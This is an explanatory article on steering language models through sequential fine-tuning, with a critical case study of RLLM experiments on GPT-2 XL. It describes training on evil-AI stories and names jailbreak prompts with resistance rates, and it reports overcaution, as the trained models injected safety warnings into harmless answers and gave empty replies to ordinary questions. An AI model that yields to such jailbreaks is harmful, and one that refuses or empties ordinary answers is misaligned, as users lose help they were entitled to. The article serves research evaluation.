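# Steering language models by sequential full-weight fine-tuning without human preference labels

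## What sequential fine-tuning without preference labels is

Sequential fine-tuning without preference labels changes a language model's behaviour by training it on several datasets, one after another. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and prepares each dataset to exemplify a wanted trait. No one compares two of the model's answers and marks the better one, as people did in training ChatGPT and most later assistants. In an independent experiment, GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, went through ten such rounds. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and in its fellows programme tested a related method on models of up to 32 billion parameters, training them first on explanatory documents and then on demonstrations.

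### The base model and the training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by drawing one token from that distribution, appending it, and repeating. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a large text corpus, and it continues text without any particular tendency to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with text about an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the same family,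 gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models give the right name, but fine-tuning changed how the model responds to a question.

The simplest tool for this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given example responses, token by token. For a prompt x and a target response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

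where θ stands for the model's weights. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the pressure to change therefore comes from tokens the model did not expect. The loss for a dataset is the average over its examples.

As Lambert notes, fine-tuning on prompts and responses uses the pretraining loss on different data. The only other change is that the developer masks the prompt tokens, so the model learns to write responses but does not learn to predict users' questions. Document training uses synthetic texts that resemble pretraining data, such as articles and stories, which have no prompt to mask.

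Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient g(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient update moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps than pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

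### Stages and pipelines

A stage is one round of training on one dataset, starting from the weights the previous round left. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and D₁, …, Dₙ the datasets in their chosen order. The pipeline is then

θₖ = Train(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ) for k = 1, …, n

where Train means running many gradient updates on the loss for Dₖ alone. The saved weights at any point are a checkpoint, and θₙ is the finished model. In full-weight fine-tuning every parameter may change at every stage.

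Only the weights need to pass from one stage to the next. By the third stage, the first dataset is no longer available, and the model retains what it learned from that data only to the extent that later updates preserve it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard ideal in continual learning, the study of training on a sequence of tasks. The ideal is to keep the summed loss over all tasks so far low, even though the earlier data are missing or restricted. In the pipeline above, each stage minimises only its own loss.

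Suppose a developer wants a small assistant that will not help people break into things. She fine-tunes a model in three stages and tests every checkpoint with the same request for a way into a neighbour's email account.

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training data | Likely response to the test request |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | random weights | a large text corpus | continues the text as a forum thread, with more questions like it |
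| θ₁ | θ₀ | 5,000 questions with helpful answers | answers as an assistant, and suggests ways to guess the password |
| θ₂ | θ₁ | 2,000 articles and stories about an assistant that respects privacy, with its reasons | can explain why privacy matters, but may still help |
| θ₃ | θ₂ | 1,000 harmful requests, each with a polite refusal and a reason | declines and gives the reason |

The last dataset consists entirely of refusals. After training on a thousand examples in a row where the correct response was to refuse, θ₃ may also refuse to help someone recover their own lost password. The developer would not see this problem in the third-stage loss, which could be very low.

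Training an adapter takes fewer resources than full-weight fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of added matrices that are trained while the existing weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), where "low-rank" means that the change to a large matrix is represented as the product of two thin ones. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers, while full-weight training has a million. The model computes with the sum of the existing matrix and the adapter's product, so removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. After full-weight training, restoring the earlier model requires a saved checkpoint. Adapters can also be trained in several stages, and many studies of sequential training use them, so those studies provide limited evidence about full-weight pipelines.

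### One after another, or all at once

The alternative is to pool the datasets, shuffle them and train once. *The Order Matters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, describes both procedures for the same data. Its pooled run trains one set of LoRA adapters on a random mixture of examples about five parts of an essay. Its sequential run trains on the parts in the order people write them (lead, position, claim, evidence, conclusion), starting each task from the parameters learned on the previous one. Shuffling treats all examples as interchangeable, so it wastes any information the order carries.

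A model with a single weight, θ, shows why mixed and sequential training can produce different weights. Suppose the loss is (θ − 1)² on the first dataset and (θ + 1)² on the second. Mixed training minimises the sum of the losses and settles at θ = 0, where each loss is 1. Sequential training moves θ to 1 and then, given enough steps, to −1, where the second loss is 0 and the first is 4. Reversing the order leaves θ at 1.

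Real models have billions of weights, so there may well be settings that satisfy both datasets, and a second stage could find one, but nothing forces it to. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a toy problem in which a region good for both objectives exists, and the sequential method still moved from one optimum to the other and missed that region. They also proved that for some datasets, a preference stage followed by SFT stays a fixed distance from the best weighted compromise however long each stage runs. The proof treats the language model as a softmax over fixed features and uses datasets constructed to produce this gap, so it shows that the gap can occur but not that it will occur with any given pair of datasets.

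Order also leaves a trace when the stages are very short. Take one step on dataset 1 and then one on dataset 2. The second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved, and to a good approximation it equals g₂ − ηH₂g₁. Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the starting point, and H₂ is the Hessian of the second loss, the matrix that describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. The two steps together lead to

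θ(1,2) ≈ θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

A single step on the sum of both losses lands at θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂), without the last term. Taking dataset 2 first gives η²H₁g₂ as the last term instead, so the two orders differ by

θ(1,2) − θ(2,1) ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

Sweeney (2026) derives this difference and its error bound in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*. In the one-weight model, starting at 0 with η = 0.1, one step on each dataset moves the weight to −0.04 in one order and to 0.04 in the other. The difference is −0.08, which matches the formula. The joint step leaves the weight at 0.

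The formula becomes less accurate as the number of training steps grows. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third, target dataset. For pairs of instruction datasets, it was right 98.1% of the time with one step per dataset and 73.1% with twenty. In separate trials on a Llama model, it was right 65.3% of the time at fifty steps, where guessing would give 50%. The main language-model tests updated only parts of the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters. A training stage commonly runs for hundreds or thousands of updates, so the formula explains why order matters but is unreliable for choosing an order. It also assumes plain gradient steps. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), which measured order effects in LoRA adapters, notes that an optimizer that uses past gradients can add an effect proportional to η, which for small steps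 is larger than one proportional to η².

A shuffled run also has an order. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) restates the familiar fact that swapping two batches changes the resulting weights, for the same reason as above. Much of this effect should cancel in a shuffled run because the datasets take turns going last many times, whereas in a pipeline one dataset goes last once, for the whole length of its stage.

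*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) compared joint and sequential training on models meant to reason in the language of the prompt. One model trained on English reasoning and ten other languages together, and another trained on English first and then on the other languages. The sequential model used the prompt's language more often on held-out inputs, but it lost part of its English ability and its accuracy fell. The paper does not specify, for this comparison, whether all weights or only an adapter changed.

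Fernando and colleagues give memory as a reason to train in sequence, since combining a preference loss with an SFT loss in one update needs a good deal more of it. That reason doesn't apply when every stage uses the same next-token loss, because the developer can shuffle the files together. The developer may still train in sequence because the earlier data is no longer available, or because they expect an early stage to change what the model learns from a later one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found such a change in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a base model on documents that explained the same preferences by different values, then fine-tuned both on identical demonstrations, and each copy generalised towards the values in its own documents. Their published summary does not specify whether they trained all weights or an adapter. The result also doesn't show whether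 separate stages work better than shuffling the same material together.

### Preference labels, and what the method does without

A preference label is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. To collect these labels, Anthropic showed crowdworkers a prompt with two model-written responses and asked them to mark the more helpful or the more harmless one (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). Training on preference labels typically uses tens of thousands of them. Lambert estimates that a human label costs around a dollar or more in 2026, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent.

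A reward model is trained on these comparisons to give each response a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, and training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. The developer can then use it to score responses that no person has seen.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both are preference-based alignment methods, and both provide evidence about what a bad response looks like. SFT lacks this evidence because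 each example gives one target and leaves the alternatives unranked.

"Without human preference labels" rules out human comparisons of model outputs, and any reward model, RLHF or DPO built on them. People may still use their judgement to write the rules the model should follow, write or commission the examples, and decide the order of the stages. A language model may generate the training texts, and an automatic filter may remove examples that break a rule or contain an error. But if the filter is a reward model trained on human comparisons, preference labels still influence the training indirectly, through the choice of data.

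The first phase of Constitutional AI fits the definition on its own. A model answers harmful prompts, criticises its answers against a written principle, and revises them. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions, and their description of this step mentions no adapter. Around ten principles replaced human labels for harm. However, the model that wrote the answers had already gone through RLHF on human labels for helpfulness, and the second phase trains on preference labels from an AI model. The claim to need no human labels therefore covers only harmlessness. Human preferences can also enter any pipeline that uses model-written data. Tülu 3's roughly one million SFT examples, for instance, come mainly from models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, so some human preferences probably reach the new model indirectly.

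### Questions the approach raises

It can be shown mathematically that the order of the fine-tuning stages generally affects the final weights. This does not show whether the effect is large enough to notice in the model's behaviour, or whether a developer can use it on purpose, for example by teaching principles before refusals.

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability or behaviour through later training. Hou and colleagues regard every round of training after pretraining as a risk to what earlier rounds established. The invented assistant above would show forgetting if θ₃ answered ordinary questions worse than θ₁ did, or if a fourth stage on an unrelated subject weakened its refusals.

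Lambert thinks developers cannot do without preference data entirely, at least where overall quality matters. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, many papers offered limited instruction tuning as a substitute for RLHF, but he reads later work as repeatedly showing that RLHF and related methods "cannot be easily dispensed with". He is concerned with general-purpose assistants. Training a model only to have a particular trait, such as refusing to blackmail someone, is a narrower task, and it might succeed without preference data even if he is right about general-purpose assistants.

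## A worked case: the layered-dataset experiments on GPT-2 XL

Between 2023 and 2025, independent researcher Miguel de Guzman fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on one small dataset after another to give it a polite, ethical persona named "Aligned AI". He called the method Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM). It grew out of his earlier Archetypal Transfer Learning, which fine-tuned the same model on artificial stories. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the earlier method yielded a "shutdown activation rate" of 57.33%, but the summary does not specify whether all weights changed.

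De Guzman ran these small experiments on a laptop. They matter for staged training mainly because in one of them he changed only the order of the datasets.

De Guzman expected artificial general intelligence within about three years. According to *The Urgency That Shaped the Method*, a 2026 retelling on his own website, he therefore wanted a method that at least 10,000 researchers could replicate, with its content in ordinary language. He also objected to RLHF because the people who rate a model's outputs pass their biases on to it. Whoever writes the datasets has much the same power, but outsiders can read a dataset, unlike a reward model.

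### Morphologies and the composed function

De Guzman uses "morphology", which in linguistics means the study of how words are formed, for any pattern that recurs across the samples of a dataset. His example is five sentences about a dog, each with five adjectives, such as loyal, playful and curious, some of which recur across the sentences. A model trained on many such sentences should learn their structure and which words go with "dog", without memorising any one sentence. An RLLM dataset repeats a more complex pattern, such as an AI that turns evil or an assistant that declines a strange question, about five hundred times with different details. Several of these datasets in sequence make a "layered morphology".

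De Guzman (2024), in *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks*, writes the ten-stage version of the pipeline as a composed function:

Y_compressed = C₁₀(C₉(…C₂(C₁(Y, X₁), X₂)…, X₉), X₁₀)

Y is GPT-2 XL, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the datasets. Each C is a "compression step", one stage of training on one dataset, so the formula is the pipeline θₖ = Train(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ) in different notation. De Guzman took the idea of compression from a talk on unsupervised learning by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The steps do not make the model smaller, and *GPT2XL-RLLM-1*, the checkpoint from the first stage of the first build, still has 1.56 billion parameters. Every build discussed below used full-weight fine-tuning, because de Guzman believed that even 2% of the weights, if left unaligned, could undo the alignment of the rest.

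The name RLLM is misleading. Reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, optimises a reward, but the model writes no responses during RLLM training, so there is nothing to reward. De Guzman calls it an unsupervised approach to a reinforcement learning method, but each stage lowers the next-token loss on a fixed set of texts. The finished models often follow an answer with a new question and then answer that too, which suggests that he trained on the questions as well as the answers, without masking the questions. If so, even the question-and-answer stages were closer to document training than to SFT.

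### The first build

The first build, which de Guzman described in December 2023, had 24 stages and 12,280 samples, or about 512 per stage. ChatGPT wrote the samples from his prompts, at about three hours per dataset, and he reviewed them only lightly. As with Tülu 3, the model-written text probably passed some human preferences on to GPT-2 XL, even though de Guzman collected no labels himself.

The training script read four samples at a time and added up the gradients from eight such batches before it changed the weights. Each update therefore used 32 samples. With one pass through the data, a stage made about

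512 / (4 × 8) = 16 updates

and the whole build made about 384. This counts each sample as one training example. If the script cut long samples into several blocks, the number would be higher.

The run made only sixteen updates, but its learning rate was 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the peak that Lambert gives for the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2. De Guzman estimated the run time at five minutes per sample on a MacBook Pro, or 1,023 hours in total.

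The finished model treated harmless questions as risky. De Guzman asked it twelve general questions at a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always picks the most probable token. All twelve answers brought in ethics or safety. The photosynthesis answer included a warning that the catalyst must not endanger users or society. The evaporation answer discussed protecting users from contaminants, then defined the process as the removal of water from the atmosphere. De Guzman conceded that he had overfitted the model to his datasets, but argued from the same answers that it was not stuck on a single theme.

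By his estimate, up to 80% of outputs also ended in unrelated text, much of it about infinity and chaos. Sometimes the model recited its own role or printed only the marker that ends a response. He compared its manner to a grumpy older man's. One likely cause is the template. In at least one prompt, he told ChatGPT to open every answer with the same statement about truthful, ethical and safe conversation. That statement was among the most regular patterns in the data, and the model learned to produce it whatever the question.

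### Version 3: ten stages

Version 2 used only three datasets and turned GPT-2 XL and two other small models into "paperclip maximisers", which put making paperclips above everything else. For version 3, de Guzman returned to the ethical persona and used ten datasets. Several draw on the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, who held that people have a capacity for harm, which he called the "shadow", and gain self-control by recognising it.

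| Dataset | Material | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | An AI becomes evil | Show the model what harm looks like (the "shadow" stage) |
| X₂ | The same AI learns to control its evil intentions and use them for good | Turn knowledge of harm into self-control ("shadow integration") |
| X₃ | A malfunctioning AI studies Jung and physics | Present chaos as a source of opportunity as well as trouble |
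| X₄ | An AI in an ethical dilemma accepts the "feminine" side of its training data | Add one side of the character |
| X₅ | The same, with the "masculine" side | Add the other side |
| X₆, X₇ | An AI acknowledges its shadow, its chaos and both sides | Join the earlier themes into one character |
| X₈ | "Aligned AI" answers questions ethically and openly | Attach the character to a name and a way of answering |
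| X₉ | Longer questions and answers on varied subjects | Widen the range |
| X₁₀ | "Aligned AI" declines weird, wrong or ambiguous questions | Teach refusal |

De Guzman included the evil AI on purpose because he thought that a model trained only on harmless text would fail once people attacked it, and that a model familiar with harm could recognise it. However, such stories might also teach the behaviour they describe.

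At about 500 samples per stage, the ten stages come to roughly 160 updates. His code is a better guide for repeating the run than the written settings, which list three different weight decays. Two of them, one for "the first 23 runs" and one for the final run, must be left over from the 24-stage build.

He tested the fine-tuned model with three adversarial prompts, texts written to make a model abandon its safety training. He generated 500 responses to each at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the responses vary.

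| Prompt | Resisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BetterDAN | 344 of 500 | 68.8% |
| AIM | 335 of 500 | 67.0% |
| Oppo | 338 of 500 | 67.6% |
| All three | 1,017 of 1,500 | 67.8% |
| Oppo, with a different request | not given | 33.4% |

*The Core Claim*, another 2026 retelling on de Guzman's website, puts the untrained GPT-2 XL at about 0% and calls the 67.8% "entirely attributable to RLLM training". The training clearly changed the model, but a comparison with the untrained model cannot show which part of the training was responsible. The last three datasets teach the model to answer as Aligned AI and to refuse, and they might have produced much of the effect without any of the stories. De Guzman did not train a model on those three alone. He also did not shuffle all ten datasets together and train once, so version 3 provides no evidence that training in stages helped.

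Version 3's resistance depended too much on the request to be a general defence, although the same retelling argues for one because the three rates are so close together. The rates do agree within sampling error, which is about two percentage points for each, but the 1,500 trials used only three texts, and all three led to the same question about harming people. When de Guzman asked that question directly, with no adversarial text around it, version 3 resisted 96.6% of the time. When he kept the Oppo text and changed the request, resistance fell by half.

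*The Core Claim* also ranks version 3 above models "50-1000x larger" that had safety training. De Guzman showed BetterDAN succeeding against five of the larger models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2-70B, but he gave examples rather than success rates. Version 3 itself failed on that prompt 156 times out of 500, so it would also count as compromised if one success were enough. One of the five was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is less than five times the size of GPT-2 XL. A fair comparison would train another copy of GPT-2 XL on preference labels and count its responses in the same way as version 3's.

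De Guzman apparently judged the responses himself. He says he reviewed more than 3,000 and that doing so made him physically ill. He gives no written rule for what counted as resisting, and no second person checked his scores. These gaps matter more than usual because many of the model's answers are hard to classify.

### What version 3 did with ordinary questions

A model that answers nothing would resist every attack, so the adversarial rates mean little without some measure of usefulness. A visitor advised de Guzman to run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, or the Machiavelli benchmark, which tests whether a model behaves ethically in text games. He started MMLU on his laptop but stopped when he saw that the estimated run time was 58 days.

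The best substitute is a set of 35 prompts whose responses he printed in full in a follow-up post, *Can RLLMv3's ability to defend against jailbreaks be attributed to datasets* (2024). Three of the prompts contain strings of random characters. Version 3 answered 17 of the 32 real questions with only "Thank you for your question. Glad to be of service." These included questions about the Great Depression, antibiotic resistance and the European Union. Many of the other answers contained only an offer to discuss the subject. These were the model's most probable responses, generated at almost zero temperature, so other samples may have been fuller.

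De Guzman was more impressed, and presented some other responses as evidence that the model could still generalise. It did stay in character on subjects far from its training data. But when he asked whether it could turn water into a solid, which only requires freezing it, the model described "a challenging and time-consuming task, requiring specialized fabrication equipment".

In another test, he asked the original model and version 3 the same 35 questions, twenty times each. Version 3 finished 2.86 times faster, which he counted as an improvement in performance. Fine-tuning does not change how much computation GPT-2 XL needs per token, so version 3's answers were most likely shorter. He also found them more coherent and polite, often with a thank-you to the user, and saw fewer invented statements. Very short answers would also produce some of these differences.

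### Moving the shadow stages

De Guzman suspected that the two shadow stages accounted for much of version 3's resistance. To test this, he trained version 7 on the same ten datasets with those two stages later in the sequence. According to *The Question That Changes Everything*, a third retelling on his website, they moved from first and second place to fourth and fifth. He expected the change to help because shadow material closer to the end of training might have more influence.

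| Test | Version 3 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about harming people | 96.6% | 195 of 200 (97.5%) |
| BetterDAN | 344 of 500 (68.8%) | 104 of 200 (52.0%) |
| Oppo, with a different request | 33.4% | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |

Resistance fell on both adversarial prompts, the opposite of what De Guzman had predicted. The two models scored about the same on the direct question, and their answers to the 35 ordinary prompts were also very similar. Version 7 answered 15 of the 32 real questions with only thanks. De Guzman noted that he would have judged the models equal without the adversarial tests. Whatever the cause, the results show that two checkpoints can look alike on ordinary prompts and differ by 17 percentage points on an adversarial one.

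Could the gap be luck in the sampling? For a rate p measured on n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 0.021 for version 3 on BetterDAN and 0.035 for version 7. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.021² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.041

and the gap of 0.168 is about 4.1 times as large. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap this wide would turn up less than once in ten thousand such comparisons. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 25 percentage points. For the Oppo prompt, de Guzman gives version 3's result only as a percentage, but 33.4% is exactly 167 of 500. If that was the count, the second gap is nearly six standard errors.

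The two models almost certainly differ, but the order of the stages may not be the reason, because de Guzman trained each order only once. A second run of version 3 with its samples shuffled differently would end at different weights and probably have a different rate on BetterDAN. If repeated runs of one order vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error for comparing the two orders is √(0.041² + 2s²). The BetterDAN gap then shrinks from four standard errors to about two if s is 0.05, and to barely more than one if s is 0.10. The value of s for this pipeline is unknown. Five runs of each order would give a rough estimate, but at the first build's speed a single ten-stage run would have taken his laptop about 17 days.

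### Whether the shadow stages caused the difference

*The Question That Changes Everything* concludes from the order test that the shadow stages are "causally responsible" for the resistance, and compares them to a child's early experiences, which shape everything learned later. De Guzman's original, milder conclusion was that placing these stages early "might be more advantageous".

Even if the gap comes from the order, the strong version of the claim doesn't follow. Moving the first two stages to fourth and fifth place also moved the next three to the front, so Version 7 began with the story about chaos and five of its ten stages changed position. Any of those changes could have lowered the rate. The direct way to test the shadow stages is to train again without them, or with neutral stories of the same length in their place. *The Urgency That Shaped the Method* concedes that no one can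 yet attribute particular behaviours to particular layers and says that such ablations are needed.

Ordinary gradient descent depends on the order of the training data, as Sweeney's formula shows for any two datasets whose gradients interact. An order effect would therefore be expected here whatever the stories were about, and it does not support the retelling's further claim of "developmental learning, not statistical optimization".

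A less flattering possibility is that the stories about an evil AI made the model worse and the later stages repaired the damage. Nine stages followed those stories in version 3 but only six in version 7, so version 7 had about fifty fewer updates after them. On this account, placing the stories early helps because the model has more time to forget them, rather than because they form a foundation. De Guzman's data fit both accounts.

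De Guzman also compared single responses at a temperature near zero. On the BetterDAN prompt, both models' responses began with the same two sentences and most of a third. Version 3 ended by mentioning a violation of its "ethical alignment" and "severe consequences", while version 7 mentioned only its "ethical code". De Guzman thought version 3 had given the stronger argument. The retelling goes further, treating the difference as one between internalised ethics and rule-following, but one clause is weak evidence for that. The wording may also be unrelated to the rates, since the same models produced hundreds of different responses at a temperature of 0.7.

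### Version 10 and a failed variant

In March 2024, de Guzman tried adding more of the material he thought was responsible. For version 10, he added 167 stories about the evil AI to the first stage, for a total of 667, and left the other nine stages and the settings unchanged. At 32 samples per update, this added only about five updates to a run of roughly 160.

| Test | Version 3 | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|
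| BetterDAN | 344 of 500 (68.8%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
| Oppo, with a different request | 33.4% | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |
| Story about a mislabelled bag | 72 of 100 (72.0%) | 147 of 200 (73.5%) |

The last test is a story in which Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes is inside. The right answer is popcorn, because she can see it. Both trained versions did much better than the original GPT-2 XL, which gave that answer 55 times in 200. This is a single prompt, though, and the training may only have made one of the two words more likely.

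Version 10 is the closest to a repeat of version 3, with the same stage order and almost the same data. Its BetterDAN result supports the order effect. The two models with the shadow stages first scored 68.8% and 67.5%, while the one with those stages later scored 52%. The first two scores are close, so variation between runs may be small on this prompt.

The Oppo result is harder to interpret. Versions 3 and 10 have the same order, yet they differ by 24 percentage points, more than the 19 points between versions 3 and 7. Five extra updates near the start may have had a larger effect than moving the stages. Or runs on this prompt may vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the stories, in which case the drop from 33.4% to 14.5% is weak evidence about order. The improvement is some evidence against the idea that the evil-AI stories do damage, because if they did, more of them should have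 made things worse.

De Guzman concluded that extra shadow stories helped only with one kind of request, and that he should next add stories in which the AI controls itself. *The Question*, the retelling of this experiment, suggests that the unchanged BetterDAN rate may be a ceiling and asks whether the model, the method or the prompt sets it. Two builds are not enough to establish a ceiling, and with 200 responses, version 10's true rate could be from about 61% to 74%.

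Another build suggests that small changes to the data can matter a lot. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the page for *RLLMv3.2 3* lists a variant of version 3 in which de Guzman replaced one dataset with questions and answers. He noted that it "failed at jailbreaks though", but gave no rate. On the page for *GPT2XL_RLLMv1*, he also lists builds numbered up to 20, three of them apparently copies of version 10 with different weight decay. Running the same prompts on all of these builds would give a first estimate of how much the rates change when the order stays fixed.

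### The claim that earlier stages survive

In *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* (2025), de Guzman claims that the model absorbs each new layer "without catastrophic forgetting of previous layers", but he reports no measurement of this. His published tests were run on finished models, and a finished model that resists an attack might have learned to do so entirely in the last three stages.

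The order test provides some indirect evidence of retention. If the position of the first two datasets really changed the final behaviour, then their effect lasted through eight later stages. But this would not show that the model retained the abilities it learned from them. The early stages could have changed how the model refuses, even if it later lost the stories.

The claim would not be hard to check, because de Guzman published the checkpoints from all ten stages of version 3. Someone could generate new stories like those in the first dataset and measure each checkpoint's loss on them. A steady rise in loss after the first stage would mean the model was forgetting what it learned from that dataset. The same test would work for the other datasets, and running the adversarial prompts on each checkpoint would show when the resistance appeared. De Guzman writes that each step strengthened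 its intended trait on adversarial prompts, but he gives no rates by stage.

### Objections from readers

A reader commenting on the 2025 post called the work "way overhyped". The reader did not object to fine-tuning, but pointed out that it does not address the open problems in value learning, such as how people could trust an AI system to decide cases on which they disagree. De Guzman agreed that his rewrite was full of hype. He said he thought of the stages as a series of worlds, each favouring a particular ethic, whose lessons might combine into a system that resists manipulation. He added that he was not certain the method worked, but had used it to turn GPT-2 XL into a paperclip maximiser, a model afraid of ice cream, and "a quasi-deity".

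Those examples partly support the reader. They show that a few hundred updates on ChatGPT-written text can give GPT-2 XL almost any persona, good or bad. De Guzman chose the persona each time, and the method did not help decide which values to choose.

Another reader, commenting on the version 3 post, doubted De Guzman's account of what adversarial prompts do. The reader had tried them on GPT-3 and GPT-4 and found that they did not bring back the base model. The models kept other habits from RLHF, such as writing rhymes when asked for a poem without them. The prompts seemed to turn the helpful persona into a harmful one, and the reader guessed that very few parameters might control the switch. De Guzman replied that both good and bad behaviour are spread through the whole network, and offered version 3 as indirect support, since he had trained the whole network. The reader answered that this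 also trains every small part of it, so the result fits either view.

The reader also warned against drawing conclusions about RLHF from GPT-2, recalling that OpenAI built GPT-3 partly because GPT-2 was not capable enough for RLHF to work well. De Guzman accepted the warning but thought the reader had ignored his evidence that GPT-2 XL is more capable than most people assume. In the version 3 post, he had hoped to try the method on a state-of-the-art model.

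## Updating every weight or training an adapter

De Guzman trained every weight of GPT-2 XL at every stage and defended this as a safety measure. An adapter would have needed far less memory. It might also have preserved more of what the model learned in earlier stages, but studies comparing the two methods have produced conflicting results.

### What each method changes

A layer in a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Each step of full-weight fine-tuning moves it to W − ηG, where G is the gradient for that matrix. A LoRA adapter leaves W alone, and the layer uses

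W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling constant that the developer chooses. Many descriptions shorten the formula to W + BA. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B sets what that pattern adds to the output. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

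The two methods diverge from the first step, even on the same batch. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the change each one makes to the matrix, which simplifies to

full: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient along the r random directions in A. Only B changes on this step, because the gradient for A is zero while B is zero. Later steps also train A, so the adapter can improve its directions, but it never has more than r of them.

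GPT-2 XL represents each token as 1,600 numbers, and some of its matrices are 1,600 by 1,600, with 2.56 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for such a matrix trains 8 × (1,600 + 1,600) = 25,600 numbers, or 1% as many. The product BA is still a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, so adding it to W changes practically every entry, but the adapter restricts how the entries can change together.

The savings in memory come mostly from the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each number it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. With the weight and the gradient themselves, that makes four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, per parameter:

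1.56 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 25 GB

Rank-8 adapters on all the linear layers in GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks would have about 9.8 million trainable numbers.

| Held in memory | Full-weight training | Rank-8 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.24 GB | 6.28 GB |
| Gradients | 6.24 GB | 0.04 GB |
| Adam's averages | 12.48 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Total | about 25 GB | about 6.4 GB |

Both totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. Although LoRA uses less memory, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that standard LoRA implementations tended to run slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

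A developer who uses adapters in a pipeline must also decide whether to keep training the same adapter across stages or to merge it into the weights after each stage and start a new one. Keeping the same adapter limits the total change to each weight matrix to the adapter's rank. With merging, ten rank-8 stages can add up to a change of rank 80.

### The unused-capacity argument

In *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses*, de Guzman argues that partial alignment "leaves unused capacity" which adversarial prompts might exploit. He also suggests that training all the weights "eliminates 'backdoors'". His reasoning seems to be that weights the training cannot reach preserve the base model's behavior, which a clever prompt can bring back. He did not train an adapter on the same datasets to test whether it was less resistant to jailbreaks.

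The argument is somewhat convincing for adapters that cover only part of the network. The first LoRA experiments adapted just two of the matrices in each attention layer and left the rest of the model fixed. But a prompt passes through both fixed and trained weights, so leaving some weights fixed is a weakness only if the layers together still produce the harmful answer. De Guzman also names "gradient hacking" as a possible attack, but that term usually means a model influencing its own training, and prompting a finished model involves no training.

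Even when every weight is free to change, training may leave some of the model's behaviour as it was. The gradient for a layer can be written as G = DXᵀ, where the columns of X are the layer's inputs on the training batch and D measures how the loss responds to its outputs. Take an input direction v at right angles to all of those inputs. Then Xᵀv = 0, and

ΔWv = −ηDXᵀv = 0

After the update, the layer responds to v exactly as before. Over a whole stage, the training texts will cover most directions to some degree, and Adam and weight decay disturb the rest, so the response to v is more likely to change slightly than not at all. Still, nothing in the data pushes that response towards safety. An adversarial prompt that produces internal states rare in training may therefore still elicit the old behaviour. LoRA offers no better protection, because its random matrix A usually makes the change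 along v nonzero but does nothing to make that change helpful.

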